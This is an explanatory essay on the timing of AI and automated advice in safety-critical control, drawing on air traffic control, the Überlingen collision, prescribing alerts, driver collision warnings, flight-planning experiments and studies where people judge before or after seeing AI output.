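# When AI advice should reach the operator in safety-critical control

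## The points in a decision at which advice can arrive

Safety-critical control means controlling a process that can kill people, or cut off a service they depend on, if it goes wrong. Air traffic controllers, pilots, train dispatchers, power grid operators and process plant staff all do it. They have had instruments and alarms for generations, but software that proposes how to respond to an alarm is newer. It might propose turning an aircraft left, holding a train or reducing a generator's output by a few megawatts. A recommendation, or advisory, is a specific action that a system proposes and a person can accept or reject.

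The designer of an advisory system has to decide when a recommendation appears, as well as what it recommends and how it looks. An operator who sees the recommendation before thinking about the problem may save the effort of searching for a solution, or may skip a search that was needed. An operator who already has a view may use the recommendation as a check or dismiss it. If it arrives after an aircraft has begun to turn, it may do little except cause confusion. Researchers disagree about which moment is best, and sometimes they are discussing different moments. It helps to go through one decision step by step.

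### One conflict, from detection to effect

In air traffic control, a conflict is a predicted convergence of two aircraft that would bring them closer than the minimum allowed distance, normally five nautical miles in en route airspace. The article *Conflict Detection* in SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety, gives an example. One aircraft is 100 miles from the point where its path crosses another's and flies at 400 knots, so it will get there in 15 minutes. If both flew at the same speed, the second aircraft would then be 20 miles behind. But the second aircraft is 60 knots faster and gains a mile every minute, so it will be only five miles behind when the first reaches the crossing. The gap will keep shrinking after that unless someone acts.

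The first step is detection, when somebody has to notice a potential conflict. A controller normally scans for aircraft at the same level, discards the pairs that plainly cannot meet and works out how close the remaining pairs will come. SKYbrary describes detection as arguably the most complex part of the job, and resolution as relatively straightforward. If that is right, some of the benefit that people credit to recommended manoeuvres may come from whatever drew attention to the pair.

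Medium-term conflict detection software can help at this stage. It compares predicted trajectories up to 20 minutes ahead, according to SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025), so it could mark this pair before the controller spots it. The mark warns of a problem without proposing a remedy. A designer could add a proposed turn to the mark, which is the earliest a recommendation could arrive.

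Next, the controller assesses how close the two aircraft will get, how far to trust the forecast in a strong wind, and whether anything else needs attention first. The controller can stretch a measuring line between the aircraft on the display, or activate a tactical tool that makes the same calculation and may also suggest a new heading. A suggestion at this point arrives when the controller knows there is a problem but has not yet chosen a solution.

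The controller then reaches a judgement about what is happening and what to do, such as slowing the second aircraft, but has not yet issued the instruction. Some control systems include a what-if probe for this moment, which SKYbrary describes as help in evaluating a "planned (but not issued) clearance". The controller enters the intended instruction, and the software displays any conflict that would result. SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, has tested this probe together with a what-else service, which covers alternatives to the planned clearance. SESAR JU's *Enhanced Conflict Detection and Resolution Support Tools Ease Complex Traffic Management Tasks* reports better situational awareness among controllers after simulations and a shadow-mode trial. That result is for a whole package of tools, so it cannot show how much the probe contributed.

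Commitment is the point at which the operator begins an action or issues an instruction. For the controller, it is the radio transmission. Changing the decision after that requires another transmission and makes the pilot undo a manoeuvre, and it may leave the aircraft in a worse geometry than the original one.

Execution also takes time. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), used earlier measurements to estimate how long. Controller and pilot needed 10.8 seconds on average to exchange a manoeuvre instruction, and an aircraft configured for landing needed 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start a climb. The report concluded that at least 20 seconds, and probably more, must pass between an alert and an effective response. En route radar updates each position only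 every 12 seconds, so the controller sees the effect on screen even later.

If the controller misses the conflicting pair of aircraft, short-term conflict alert still gives up to two minutes' warning, according to EUROCONTROL (2017), the European air navigation organisation. Its guidelines justify the alert on the grounds that human attention is selective. EUROCONTROL distinguishes such safety nets from decision support tools. A safety net exists only to increase safety and does not change how controllers work, and planners must not count on it when they calculate how much traffic a sector can take. SESAR JU expects controllers who receive the alert to assess the situation immediately and act, so they have to assess, judge and commit within what is left of the two minutes.

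When a collision is closer still, a separate system in the cockpit advises the pilots directly. Controllers and pilots may then be reacting to automated outputs about the same pair of aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that European air traffic managers were concerned that the two reactions could weaken each other, because engineers developed the systems independently. The concern arose from studies after the fatal mid-air collision of 1 July 2002.

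Two intervals on this timeline need names. Lead time is the interval between an advisory and the event it should prevent. The time budget is the part of the remaining time that the operator can spend on deciding:

time budget = time until the event − time the action needs to take effect

With a two-minute warning, a 10.8-second exchange and a 12-second aircraft response, the budget is about 97 seconds. The real budget is smaller, because an aircraft that has just begun to climb is not yet at a safe distance. The same subtraction applies to other safety-critical systems. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, call the moment when the budget reaches zero the Last Time To Decide. In their example, the operator must start early enough to relieve an overloaded power line before the expansion of the hot conductor forces an automatic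 disconnection.

### Before the judgement, or before the action

Whether advice should come before the operator forms a judgement is easily confused with whether it should come before the operator acts. Advice can come before the action without coming before the judgement. For example, a controller might receive a recommendation after deciding to slow the second aircraft but before transmitting the instruction.

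In advice-first order, the system displays its recommendation before the operator has formed a view. In judgement-first order, the operator forms or records a view, then sees the recommendation, and can still revise the view before acting. Both orders provide advice before the operator commits to an action, so the objection that late advice is useless applies to judgement-first order only when too little time remains to use the recommendation.

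The 2007 FAA report offers some indirect evidence that the interval exists in practice. In a sample of conflict alerts from US facilities, 15% of those in en route centres lasted more than 84 seconds, and 33% of those in terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports, lasted more than 35 seconds. These alerts would have ended sooner if controllers and pilots had responded immediately. Allendoerfer and colleagues suspected that controllers had judged that the situation did not need immediate action and wanted to see how it developed before committing. They inferred this from the durations, and some of the long alerts came from military aircraft flying close together. Still, the explanation is plausible because skilled people can hold a plan in reserve.

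The same report suggests that setting the time of an alert does not reliably control whether it comes before or after the controller's own assessment. The researchers compared voice recordings with 607 conflict alerts. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in en route centres and 44% in terminal facilities, often because the flights had a special status, such as military or training flights. When controllers did respond to the conflict, they had done so before the alert 67% of the time. Responses include telling a pilot about nearby traffic, so a response does not always mean a commitment to a manoeuvre, but it does mean that the controller had seen and assessed the problem.

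If a designer had added a recommended turn to each of those alerts, the recommendation would have followed the controller's judgement for most of the conflicts that drew a response and might have preceded it for others, even though the software behaved identically in both cases. A longer horizon, such as the 20 minutes of medium-term detection, would presumably make advice come first more often, but it would not guarantee that order. To ensure that judgement comes first, a system needs some sign of the operator's judgement, such as a recorded choice or a request for a check. The what-if probe provides that sign without an extra step, because the controller has to enter a plan to use it.

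Laboratory tasks can blur the two questions in the same way. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 psychology undergraduates steer a simulated ship away from a collision. Each participant watched the ships for 16 seconds, then saw a recommended turn, and had 8 seconds to pause the scenario and choose a manoeuvre that could not be changed afterwards. The advice always came before the action, but it is unclear whether it came before the judgement, since 16 seconds is long enough to form a view and the procedure had no step for recording one. An experiment like this can provide some evidence about whether people follow advice, but very little about the order in which advice and judgement should come.

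### What advice can do to a judgement

The argument over whether operators should see advice before or after making an initial decision is largely about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees or forms. Operators may rely too heavily on a recommendation they see first, but if they decide first, they may hold to that decision and dismiss a good correction.

Automation bias is narrower. It means relying on an automated output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 design standard, divides the resulting errors into two kinds. Errors of omission occur when the automation fails and the operator does not notice the anomaly. Errors of commission occur when the operator accepts an automated decision without cross-checking it or despite contrary information. A late or missing recommendation can lead to errors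 of omission, and a wrong one can lead to errors of commission.

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe outcomes, whereas automation bias is a way of thinking. An operator can weigh all the evidence carefully and still accept a wrong recommendation, which is overreliance without automation bias.

Underreliance gets less attention than it should. In an earlier ship experiment by Wickens and colleagues, which Pharmer and colleagues describe, student participants followed the aid 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. If both figures count the same trials, participants rejected correct advice in at least 16% of trials, even if they caught every error. They followed 89% of recommendations to turn right, which agreed with the collision rules they had learned, but only 63% of recommendations to turn left,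 which did not. Ships passed more than twice as far apart when participants complied. The task was simplified, and ship's officers and controllers have far more experience than students to weigh against the software's advice. It is unclear whether that experience would make their rejections more accurate or only more frequent.

Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to the operator's capacity. Researchers measure it with rating scales, physiological signals such as heart rate or pupil size, or a second task that the operator performs less well as the main task takes more attention. A single rating at the end of a session is poorly suited to studying timing, because it averages over the moments when advice helped and the moments when it interrupted.

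The engineer Mica Endsley describes three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. In the example above, the controller perceives two positions and speeds, understands that the paths cross and the second aircraft is gaining, and anticipates a gap of less than five miles. In the best-known method of measuring situation awareness, researchers freeze a simulation, blank the displays and ask the operator questions about the situation. They can also ask questions while the work continues, or have operators rate their own awareness. Self-ratings deserve some caution, because people do not know what they have missed.

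### From information to automatic action

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts alone. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The separation matters for timing because a system can do a great deal of analysis without recommending an action.

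Only four arrangements matter here. The system may supply information, including warnings. It may recommend an action, which the operator then carries out. It may carry out an action once the operator consents, so that approval is the commitment to act. Or it may act unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time, so an operator who is still thinking when the time runs out has in effect agreed.

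A control-room prototype presented by Mussi and colleagues shows the difference between the first two points. One panel lists alerts, such as an overloaded line between two nodes of a power grid, and another lists recommendations, such as a 3-megawatt reduction at one generator. A designer could show the alerts immediately and hold back the recommendations. Much of the older research cannot settle whether that would be wise because, as Pharmer and colleagues note, most studies of how people depend on automated aids have used aids that diagnose a situation but do not recommend actions.

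### Three positions on timing

The advice-first position is that the software should show a recommendation as soon as it has a usable one, because advice can prevent harm only if the operator receives it before acting and has time to use it.

The judgement-first position is that operators should work out their own answer before they see the software's, and should then be able to revise it before they commit to it.

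The third position, continuous support, is that the system should help the operator assess the situation and the options at all times, whether or not it ever recommends an action.

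## The case for giving advice before the operator acts

Advice-first, judgement-first and continuous support all allow help to reach operators before they commit to an action. Supporters of advice-first order rely most heavily on the claim that help should arrive by then, which is easier to defend than the claim that it should arrive before the operator has formed a view. The argument for the first claim has three steps, and only the last depends on psychology.

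The case for giving advice before the operator acts starts with actions that are impossible or slow to reverse. An operator who vents gas from a process plant cannot recapture it, and one who shuts down a large steam unit at a power station may wait hours before it can generate again. Advice against either action is useless after the operator has acted.

Operators can reverse some actions, but doing so takes time, and other people may already have acted on the first instruction. Suppose an air traffic controller tells an aircraft to descend and then receives a better suggestion. At 10.8 seconds for each radio exchange and 12 for each response by the aircraft, the first instruction and its correction use up about 46 seconds of a two-minute warning. By then, a neighbouring controller may have moved traffic out of the way. In rail control, a dispatcher may have told the next station what to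 expect.

Neither step assumes any weakness in the operator. Let L(A) be the expected loss from the operator's own plan and L(B) the expected loss from the recommended action. Before acting, the operator should prefer the recommendation if

L(B) < L(A)

Once the operator has begun plan A, switching makes sense only if

L(B) + C(t) < L(A)

where C(t) is the cost of reversing after t seconds, which usually grows. A recommendation that deserved acceptance before commitment may therefore deserve rejection ten seconds later. Researchers who count every ignored late recommendation as underreliance may be counting some sound decisions.

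The third step is that people discount evidence against a choice they have already made, so they may reject late advice even when reversing the choice would still help. The conclusion is that operators will probably ignore advice that arrives after they have committed, or that a team will argue about it while time runs out.

### What people do with advice after a choice

Much of the evidence on discounting comes from judge-adviser experiments, in which one participant makes the final decision and others can only recommend. In *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995), Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley grouped each judge with two advisers and varied whether the judge made a tentative choice before receiving the advice or had it from the outset. Experiments on AI advice often use the same comparison.

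Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger, in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), had participants estimate the dates of historical events, see another person's estimate and then give a final answer. Researchers usually express the influence of advice in such tasks as a weight:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first answers 1800, receives the advice 1850 and settles on 1815 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 1 means adopting the advice entirely, and 0 means ignoring it. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that participants gave their own estimates more weight than the advice, a pattern they called egocentric discounting. This discounting is usually a mistake when the participant and the adviser know equally little, because the average of two independent guesses tends to be more accurate than either guess. One explanation is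 that people can recall the reasons for their own answer but cannot see the adviser's reasons.

These experiments also complicate the case. Participants had not committed to their first estimate and could change it without penalty. If people already discount advice once they have formed a judgement, giving it before they act does not avoid the problem.

A racetrack study comes closer to isolating the effect of commitment. In *Postdecision Dissonance at Post Time* (1968), Robert Knox and James Inkster asked people at a betting window how likely their horse was to win. Those who had just placed a two-dollar bet were more confident than those who were about to place one. The two groups had presumably done much the same thinking, so placing the bet most likely raised confidence. However, a bettor can do nothing more about the race, whereas a controller can still transmit.

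Choices also affect how people weigh later evidence. Talluri, Urai and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence* (2018), showed observers a field of moving dots and asked on which side of a reference line the dots were heading. They then showed the observers a second field and asked them to estimate the average direction of both. The second field influenced the estimate more when it agreed with the observer's earlier choice. The task is very different from control work, but the result shows that selective weighing can occur within seconds, even in people with no reputation to protect.

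Aviation psychologists use the term plan continuation error for a crew that keeps to its original plan when changed conditions call for a different one. Typically, the crew continues a landing approach into worsening weather. Orasanu, Martin and Davison, in *Cognitive and Contextual Factors in Aviation Accidents* (2001), found this pattern repeatedly in airline accidents. Accident files leave out crews who continued in similar conditions and landed safely, so they cannot show how often continuing is the wrong decision. The warning signs also tend to be ambiguous and build up slowly, so some of these crews may have misread the situation rather than been reluctant to change plans.

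### The Überlingen collision, second by second

The mid-air collision of 1 July 2002 is the obvious real case to compare with these experiments, because one crew received a recommendation just as they began to do the opposite. A Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided at night with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two pilots near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on both aircraft.

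*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU), reconstructs the flights of two aircraft from radar, radio and cockpit recordings. The aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, both under the control of Zurich. One controller was covering two workstations and two radio frequencies while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict alert from his screens, and he was also dealing with a delayed Airbus and a faulty telephone system.

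Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which first alerts pilots to nearby traffic without recommending a maneuver. If the danger grows, the computers on the two aircraft coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as the final layer of protection, most active in the last minute before a collision.

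| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 103 | The last moment for a normal descent instruction that would preserve the required separation passes. The controller has not noticed the conflict. |
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits. |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 feet and to expedite. The transmission lasts almost eight seconds, and the instructor in command orders the descent before it ends. |
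| 36 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the control column forward. In the same second, TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS is calling for a climb. The instructor answers: "He is guiding us down." The copilot asks: "Descend?" |
| 30 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls the column back, and the descent stops steepening. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it. |
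| 27 | The pilot pushes the column forward again. The descent soon exceeds 2,000 feet per minute. |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster. |
| About 20 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft is to their right. It is to their left. |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a TCAS descent by radio. The controller does not hear it. |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster. The copilot repeats the advisory. |
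| 5 | The Tupolev's pilot begins to pull back. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The recommendation to climb came at almost the same moment as the crew committed to descending. The official appendices, which open with a *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, put the start of the descent two seconds before the recommendation. Whichever came first, the instructor had already given his order. The BFU assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not told them to descend first. This is the accident's best support for the view that the sequence mattered, but it is the investigators' inference about something that did not happen.

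The Boeing crew provides a partial comparison. They received their TCAS advisory in the same second as the Tupolev crew, had no earlier instruction to weigh against it, and switched off the autopilot within about two seconds to descend. But the Boeing pilots had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator and the Tupolev pilots had not, so the earlier instruction was not the only difference between the crews.

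Apart from the contrary advice, which the copilot raised twice and nobody took up, most of the evidence that reached the Tupolev crew after they chose to descend favoured descending. Selective weighing may therefore not explain why they continued. The controller repeated his instruction more emphatically and added that the conflicting traffic was at 36,000 feet, which by then was above them. In a dissenting statement in the appendices, the Russian Federation argued that a crew already at 35,500 feet could not follow an advisory to climb towards traffic they had just learned was overhead. The two aircraft had been at almost the same height when TCAS first told the crew to climb, so this is an example of the growing penalty for reversal in the second inequality.

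The controller also made a commitment. When he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and turned to the Airbus. The Boeing crew's report then came at the same time as a call from the Airbus. This late information did not influence him because he had moved on and never took it in, not because he discounted it.

### How far the timing was to blame

The Tupolev crew had no clear rule for resolving the contradiction. Their operations manual treated air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and described a climb advisory as a recommendation, but another passage prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. International documents left pilots free to use their own judgement.

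In October 2002, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, require pilots to follow TCAS advisories unless it was too dangerous to comply. Pilots would have to follow the advisory whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after it. ICAO later gave advisories this precedence. The change did not affect when pilots received the advisory or the instruction.

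In another statement in the appendices, Switzerland cited a simulation in which the first TCAS advisories produced a safe vertical separation if both crews followed them accurately. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction would have averted the collision if TCAS had not intervened. Either one came early enough to prevent the collision without the other. They were dangerous because they contradicted each other within seconds and the crew had no settled rule for choosing between them.

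Timing did contribute earlier. The controller gave his instruction a minute too late to keep the required separation, and a timely instruction would have left no conflict for TCAS to resolve. According to the BFU, the missing visual alert would have drawn his attention to the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. That alert warns of a conflict without proposing a manoeuvre, so this part of the accident supports early help in general more than early recommendations.

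The remedy has limited use elsewhere. The BFU thought pilots had no better basis for a decision in those last seconds than the TCAS advisory, which is a good reason to make them obey it. A grid operator or train dispatcher often has a better basis, and is supposed to be able to reject what the software proposes. Giving such a recommendation automatic precedence would turn it into an order. So designers of ordinary advisories have to rely more on timing than the regulators did after Überlingen.

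### Prescribing alerts that come at the end

In a less dramatic case from medicine, reversing the decision takes no physical effort. For *Too much, too late*, Hayward, Thomson and colleagues (2013) video-recorded 112 consultations with eight general practitioners at three UK practices. The practices' software displayed information and safety alerts when the doctor generated a prescription.

The doctors issued 132 prescriptions, 81 of which triggered at least one alert. Of the 117 alerts, three led the doctor to check the prescription and none led to a change. According to Fierce Healthcare's summary of the recordings, *E-prescribing alerts often 'too much, too late' for docs*, more than half the discussion of the problem was over in most consultations before the doctor turned to the computer. By the time an alert appeared, the doctor had explained the options and chosen a treatment with the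 patient, and had sometimes explained how to take it.

To change the prescription at that point, the doctor would have had to reopen an agreement with the patient. Operators in control work face a similar coordination problem, because they may already have told a pilot or substation staff what is going to happen. Hayward's team concluded that support should come much earlier. According to the medical magazine Pulse, they suggested showing personalised information about potential treatments while the doctor was still considering what to prescribe.

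The recordings do not show that earlier alerts would have worked better, because no group of doctors received them. If many of the 117 alerts were irrelevant, the doctors were right to ignore them and would have been right to do so at any point in the consultation. There were also only eight doctors, so the habits of one or two could have shifted the totals.

Another difficulty with using this study against late advice is that its alerts appeared while the doctor was still generating the prescription, which is after the judgement but, strictly speaking, before the action. The judgement-first position would place a recommendation in that same interval, and none of the alerts in this study changed a prescription.

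In a team, advice can also arrive before the action but reach the wrong person. Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues followed 46 doctors in 14 specialty teams on hospital ward rounds. Senior doctors strongly influenced the prescribing decisions but rarely used the ordering system. Junior doctors entered most of the orders, nearly always ignored the alerts and never mentioned them to the other doctors on the round. Although the alerts appeared before the order was placed, the decision had already been made, and the junior doctor who saw them had little authority to reconsider it. A control room where one person plans and another enters the commands could have the same problem.

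### Alarms after the driver has begun to brake

Experiments on collision alarms in cars can vary the timing directly, which the prescribing study could not do. A forward collision warning system sounds an alarm when a driver is closing too fast on the vehicle ahead. The alarm does not explicitly recommend an action, but the driver should have little doubt about what to do.

Abe and Richardson compared early, middle and late alarms in a driving simulator (*The effect of alarm timing on driver behaviour*). Drivers responded to an imminent collision sooner with early alarms than with middle or late ones. They trusted late alarms less than early or middle ones.

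*Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems* (Abe and Richardson, 2005) describes a second simulator experiment, which tested speeds of 40, 60 and 70 miles per hour and gaps of 1.7 and 2.2 seconds behind the car in front (about 46 and 59 metres at 60 miles per hour). Drivers considered an alarm late if it sounded after they had started braking, and their trust in the system then fell substantially. How promptly the alarm sounded affected their trust more than any improvement it made to their braking.

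That last result suggests that a late alarm doesn't help with the present event and may also weaken the driver's response to the next one, when the driver might need the alarm. The same could be happening in air traffic control. Controllers in the FAA's sample who responded to a conflict had usually done so before the alert. If controllers react as drivers do, they will gradually learn from such alerts, even accurate ones, that the system has little to offer. But the drivers were judging an alarm about a hazard directly in front of them. A controller with many aircraft on the screen may value a late alert as confirmation that nothing else needs attention.

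Earlier advice is not always more convincing, because a driver who hears an alarm before any danger is visible may think it is false. Matsuoka found that drivers accepted an early signal when the collision risk was high or medium. Matsuoka thought that lower-risk situations might need further work.

### Advice after the judgement and before the action

The most serious objection to early advice is that it may replace the operator's thinking. A controller who sees a proposed turn before studying the traffic may only check that it looks reasonable, and a wrong proposal can pass that check.

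Abe and Richardson's own work gives the objection some support. In their simulator study of false and missing alarms (Abe and Richardson, 2006), drivers used to early alarms tended to respond to false ones, and reacted late when the alarm failed to sound in a critical situation. Drivers used to late alarms were reluctant to respond to false ones, and a missing alarm made no difference to them. Early alarms produced faster braking when the system worked, but they had apparently replaced some of the drivers' own watching. Drivers therefore made errors of commission (responding to false alarms) and omission (reacting late when no alarm sounded) with the early alarms, which they trusted more than late ones.

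The usual reply is that operators can avoid this danger by forming their own judgement first and then seeing the advice before they act. The argument that some actions are irreversible or hard to reverse doesn't require operators to see a recommendation before thinking.

The reply is logically sound, but its practical value depends on whether people revise judgements they have already formed. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants revised theirs too little, Hayward's doctors did not revise theirs at all, and radiologists who record provisional findings before seeing an AI's output rarely change them.

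Still, people may be less willing to change a judgement once they have shared it. The doctors had already agreed a treatment with a patient, and the Tupolev's instructor had given his order aloud in front of his crew. A controller who enters a planned clearance in a what-if probe has not yet told anyone the plan, and has asked the software to check it for faults. That controller may accept criticism more easily than an operator who has already announced a decision and is then interrupted by an alert.

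## The case for letting the operator judge before seeing the advice

Part of the operator's job is to catch wrong recommendations, which requires a view of the situation that did not come from the software. Operators can form that view if they judge before seeing the advice. If the advice were always right, asking them to judge first would be a mistake, because people revise their own judgements too little and would make too little use of the advice.

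A recommendation can shape an operator's view of the situation without the operator noticing. Suppose a grid operator sees an alert about an overloaded line and, beside it, a proposal to cut output at one generator. The operator will naturally check whether the cut would relieve the line, and it probably would. But the operator may never ask whether a line under repair is about to return to service, or whether a different generator could do the job with less disruption, because even a careful check of the proposal covers only the facts that the proposal made relevant. An operator who had to find a remedy for the overload without a proposal would be more likely to consider both possibilities.

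Some simple arithmetic explains why this matters:

P(both wrong) = P(system wrong) × P(operator wrong, given that the system is wrong)

Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases, and an operator working alone would be wrong in 10% of those. Both would then be wrong in one case in 200. If seeing the wrong recommendation first raises the operator's error rate in those cases to 40%, both would be wrong in one case in 50. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the argument for having the operator judge first. The order doesn't affect the system's error rate, but it can affect how often the operator makes the same mistake.

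An operator who judges first is still not fully independent of the software, because both often work from the same sensors and forecasts. The weak point of the case is the assumption, built into the arithmetic, that an operator who has judged correctly will stick to that judgement after seeing a wrong recommendation.

### Thirty pilots and a poor route

The evidence nearest to control work comes from airline flight planning. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, randomly assigned 30 airline pilots to three versions of a computer planning tool, ten to each. The pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to decide what the aircraft should do in each of four simulated flights that had run into bad weather.

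Every version displayed current and forecast weather on a map and calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route the pilot entered. In the sketching version, pilots built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. The on-request version added a search tool that found the shortest route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and rain. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a recommended route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

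The researchers chose the third flight to test bad advice, because they knew the computer would recommend a poor route. The aircraft had just left Cheyenne for San Antonio, and thunderstorms lay scattered across its path, some of them reaching 10,000 feet higher than it could fly. A route to the west was better, but the computer treated the forecast as certain and recommended going east, through a gap between two severe storms that might have merged.

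| Version | When a recommended route appeared | Portland to Chicago area: took the computer's route | Oakland to Joliet: took the slower southern route | Cheyenne to San Antonio: took the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | Never | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| On request | When the pilot asked | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | At the start | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

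*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, emphasised that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the difference was four pilots against one. If the three versions had made no difference, a spread as wide as 1, 3 and 4 would still turn up about 30% of the time, by the chi-square test that the researchers applied to the other flights. The result fits the judgement-first position, but the position should not rest on it.

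The Portland flight provides firmer evidence that the recommendation changed how pilots thought. All 30 pilots went north of the storm. Nearly everyone with a search function took the computer's route, whereas six of the ten sketchers stayed farther from the storm, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The sketchers had to choose each leg of the route, so they enlarged the map and saw that one leg passed close to the forecast storm. Several then considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the computer's route on the national map and decided it was fine.

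The pilots' attention narrowed on the Portland flight, but this did no harm because all the northern routes were reasonable. The narrowing did cause harm on the San Antonio flight, but in too few pilots to be sure how much.

Pilots using the on-request version could study the weather for as long as they liked before asking for a route, but on the Portland flight they still followed the computer as often as pilots who saw the recommendation at once. One of them had already decided to go north when he ran the search. "That looks like about what I would have in mind," he said of the result, and he accepted it. His judgement was too general to conflict with anything in the computer's plan except its direction. A judgement probably has to be about as detailed as the recommendation to work as a check on it. A controller, for example, would have to decide the heading and the moment of the turn as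 well as which aircraft to turn.

### How careful pilots came to accept it

Layton and colleagues found that the four pilots in the automatic group who accepted the eastern route had thought about their choice. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group, who saw a recommendation first, worked out routes in more than one direction on that flight, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the on-request group.

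Several pilots plotted the western route, saw moderate turbulence in its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They had no other alternative in mind, so they went back to the eastern route without asking what would happen to it if the storms moved. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

These pilots did search for evidence, which doesn't fit the usual picture of automation bias. The recommendation influenced them as the option left when others failed, so they never compared it fairly with the alternatives. Layton's team considered "overreliance" too shallow a label to guide a designer, and I think most readers of the pilots' routes would agree.

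Sketching one's own route did not guarantee a good choice either. One sketcher, who saw no recommendation, arrived at the same poor eastern route because he kept choosing the next point that looked safest and never compared whole routes. He too said later that the western route was better. Another sketcher's route went east around the entire storm system and would have used 24% more fuel than the more reasonable western route.

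Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about timing. All the pilots saw the flights in the same order, so those in the automatic group had received two good recommendations before the bad one, and some of their acceptance may have reflected trust the system had earned. More importantly, the study compared early advice with advice on request and with no recommended route, but no version of the tool asked pilots to record a plan before showing them a recommendation. The results therefore support the concern behind judgement-first order but don't show whether that order would help.

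Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Their work is closer to that of a control room than a pilot's is. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, concluded from both groups that a recommendation given early in a person's own evaluation can influence both how that person assesses the situation and how they compare the alternatives. The effect on assessment is more worrying for control work, because an operator who has misread the situation will judge every later option based on that mistake.

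Both groups were planning around weather, which gave them time to draw and compare routes. The results apply best to similar decisions, such as rerouting traffic around a storm or rescheduling trains after a line closure, and less well to a conflict alert that leaves two minutes to act.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

Testing this remedy requires an experiment in which people judge first, then see the AI's answer and can revise their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments, both using criminal cases. Members of the public read witness testimonies that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence, and they received an assessment of the defendant's guilt that supposedly came from an AI.

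In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged the probability of guilt in three cases as high, medium or low. The AI was wrong about the last case. Seventy-six people saw the AI's assessment first and had to confirm or modify it, then gave their own judgement with the assessment off the screen. The other 74 gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or modify it.

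When the AI was wrong, 66% of the people who judged first gave the right answer before seeing its assessment, compared with only 37% of those who had already seen it. Supporters of judging first tend to like this result, and it is good evidence that a wrong assessment damages later thinking, even after it has left the screen. But it compares people who had seen bad advice with people who hadn't seen it yet.

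The answer given after both steps matters most for a controller or grid operator, because it is the one they act on. Among people who judged first, accuracy fell from 66% to 43% after they saw the AI's wrong assessment. People who saw the AI's assessment first were 34% accurate when they confirmed or modified it. The difference between 43% and 34% was not statistically significant. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a small disadvantage for judging first to an advantage of more than 20 percentage points.

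Few people in either group simply adopted the AI's error (10 of those who judged first and 15 of those who saw the AI first). Most of the lost accuracy came from the remaining answers. After seeing the wrong assessment, 32 of the 74 people who had judged first settled on "medium", which matched neither the testimonies nor the AI's answer. They seem to have compromised between the two. That is reasonable with two estimates of a number, but many control decisions have no safe middle option. A controller who wants to turn an aircraft left and sees a recommendation to turn it right gains nothing by leaving it on its present heading.

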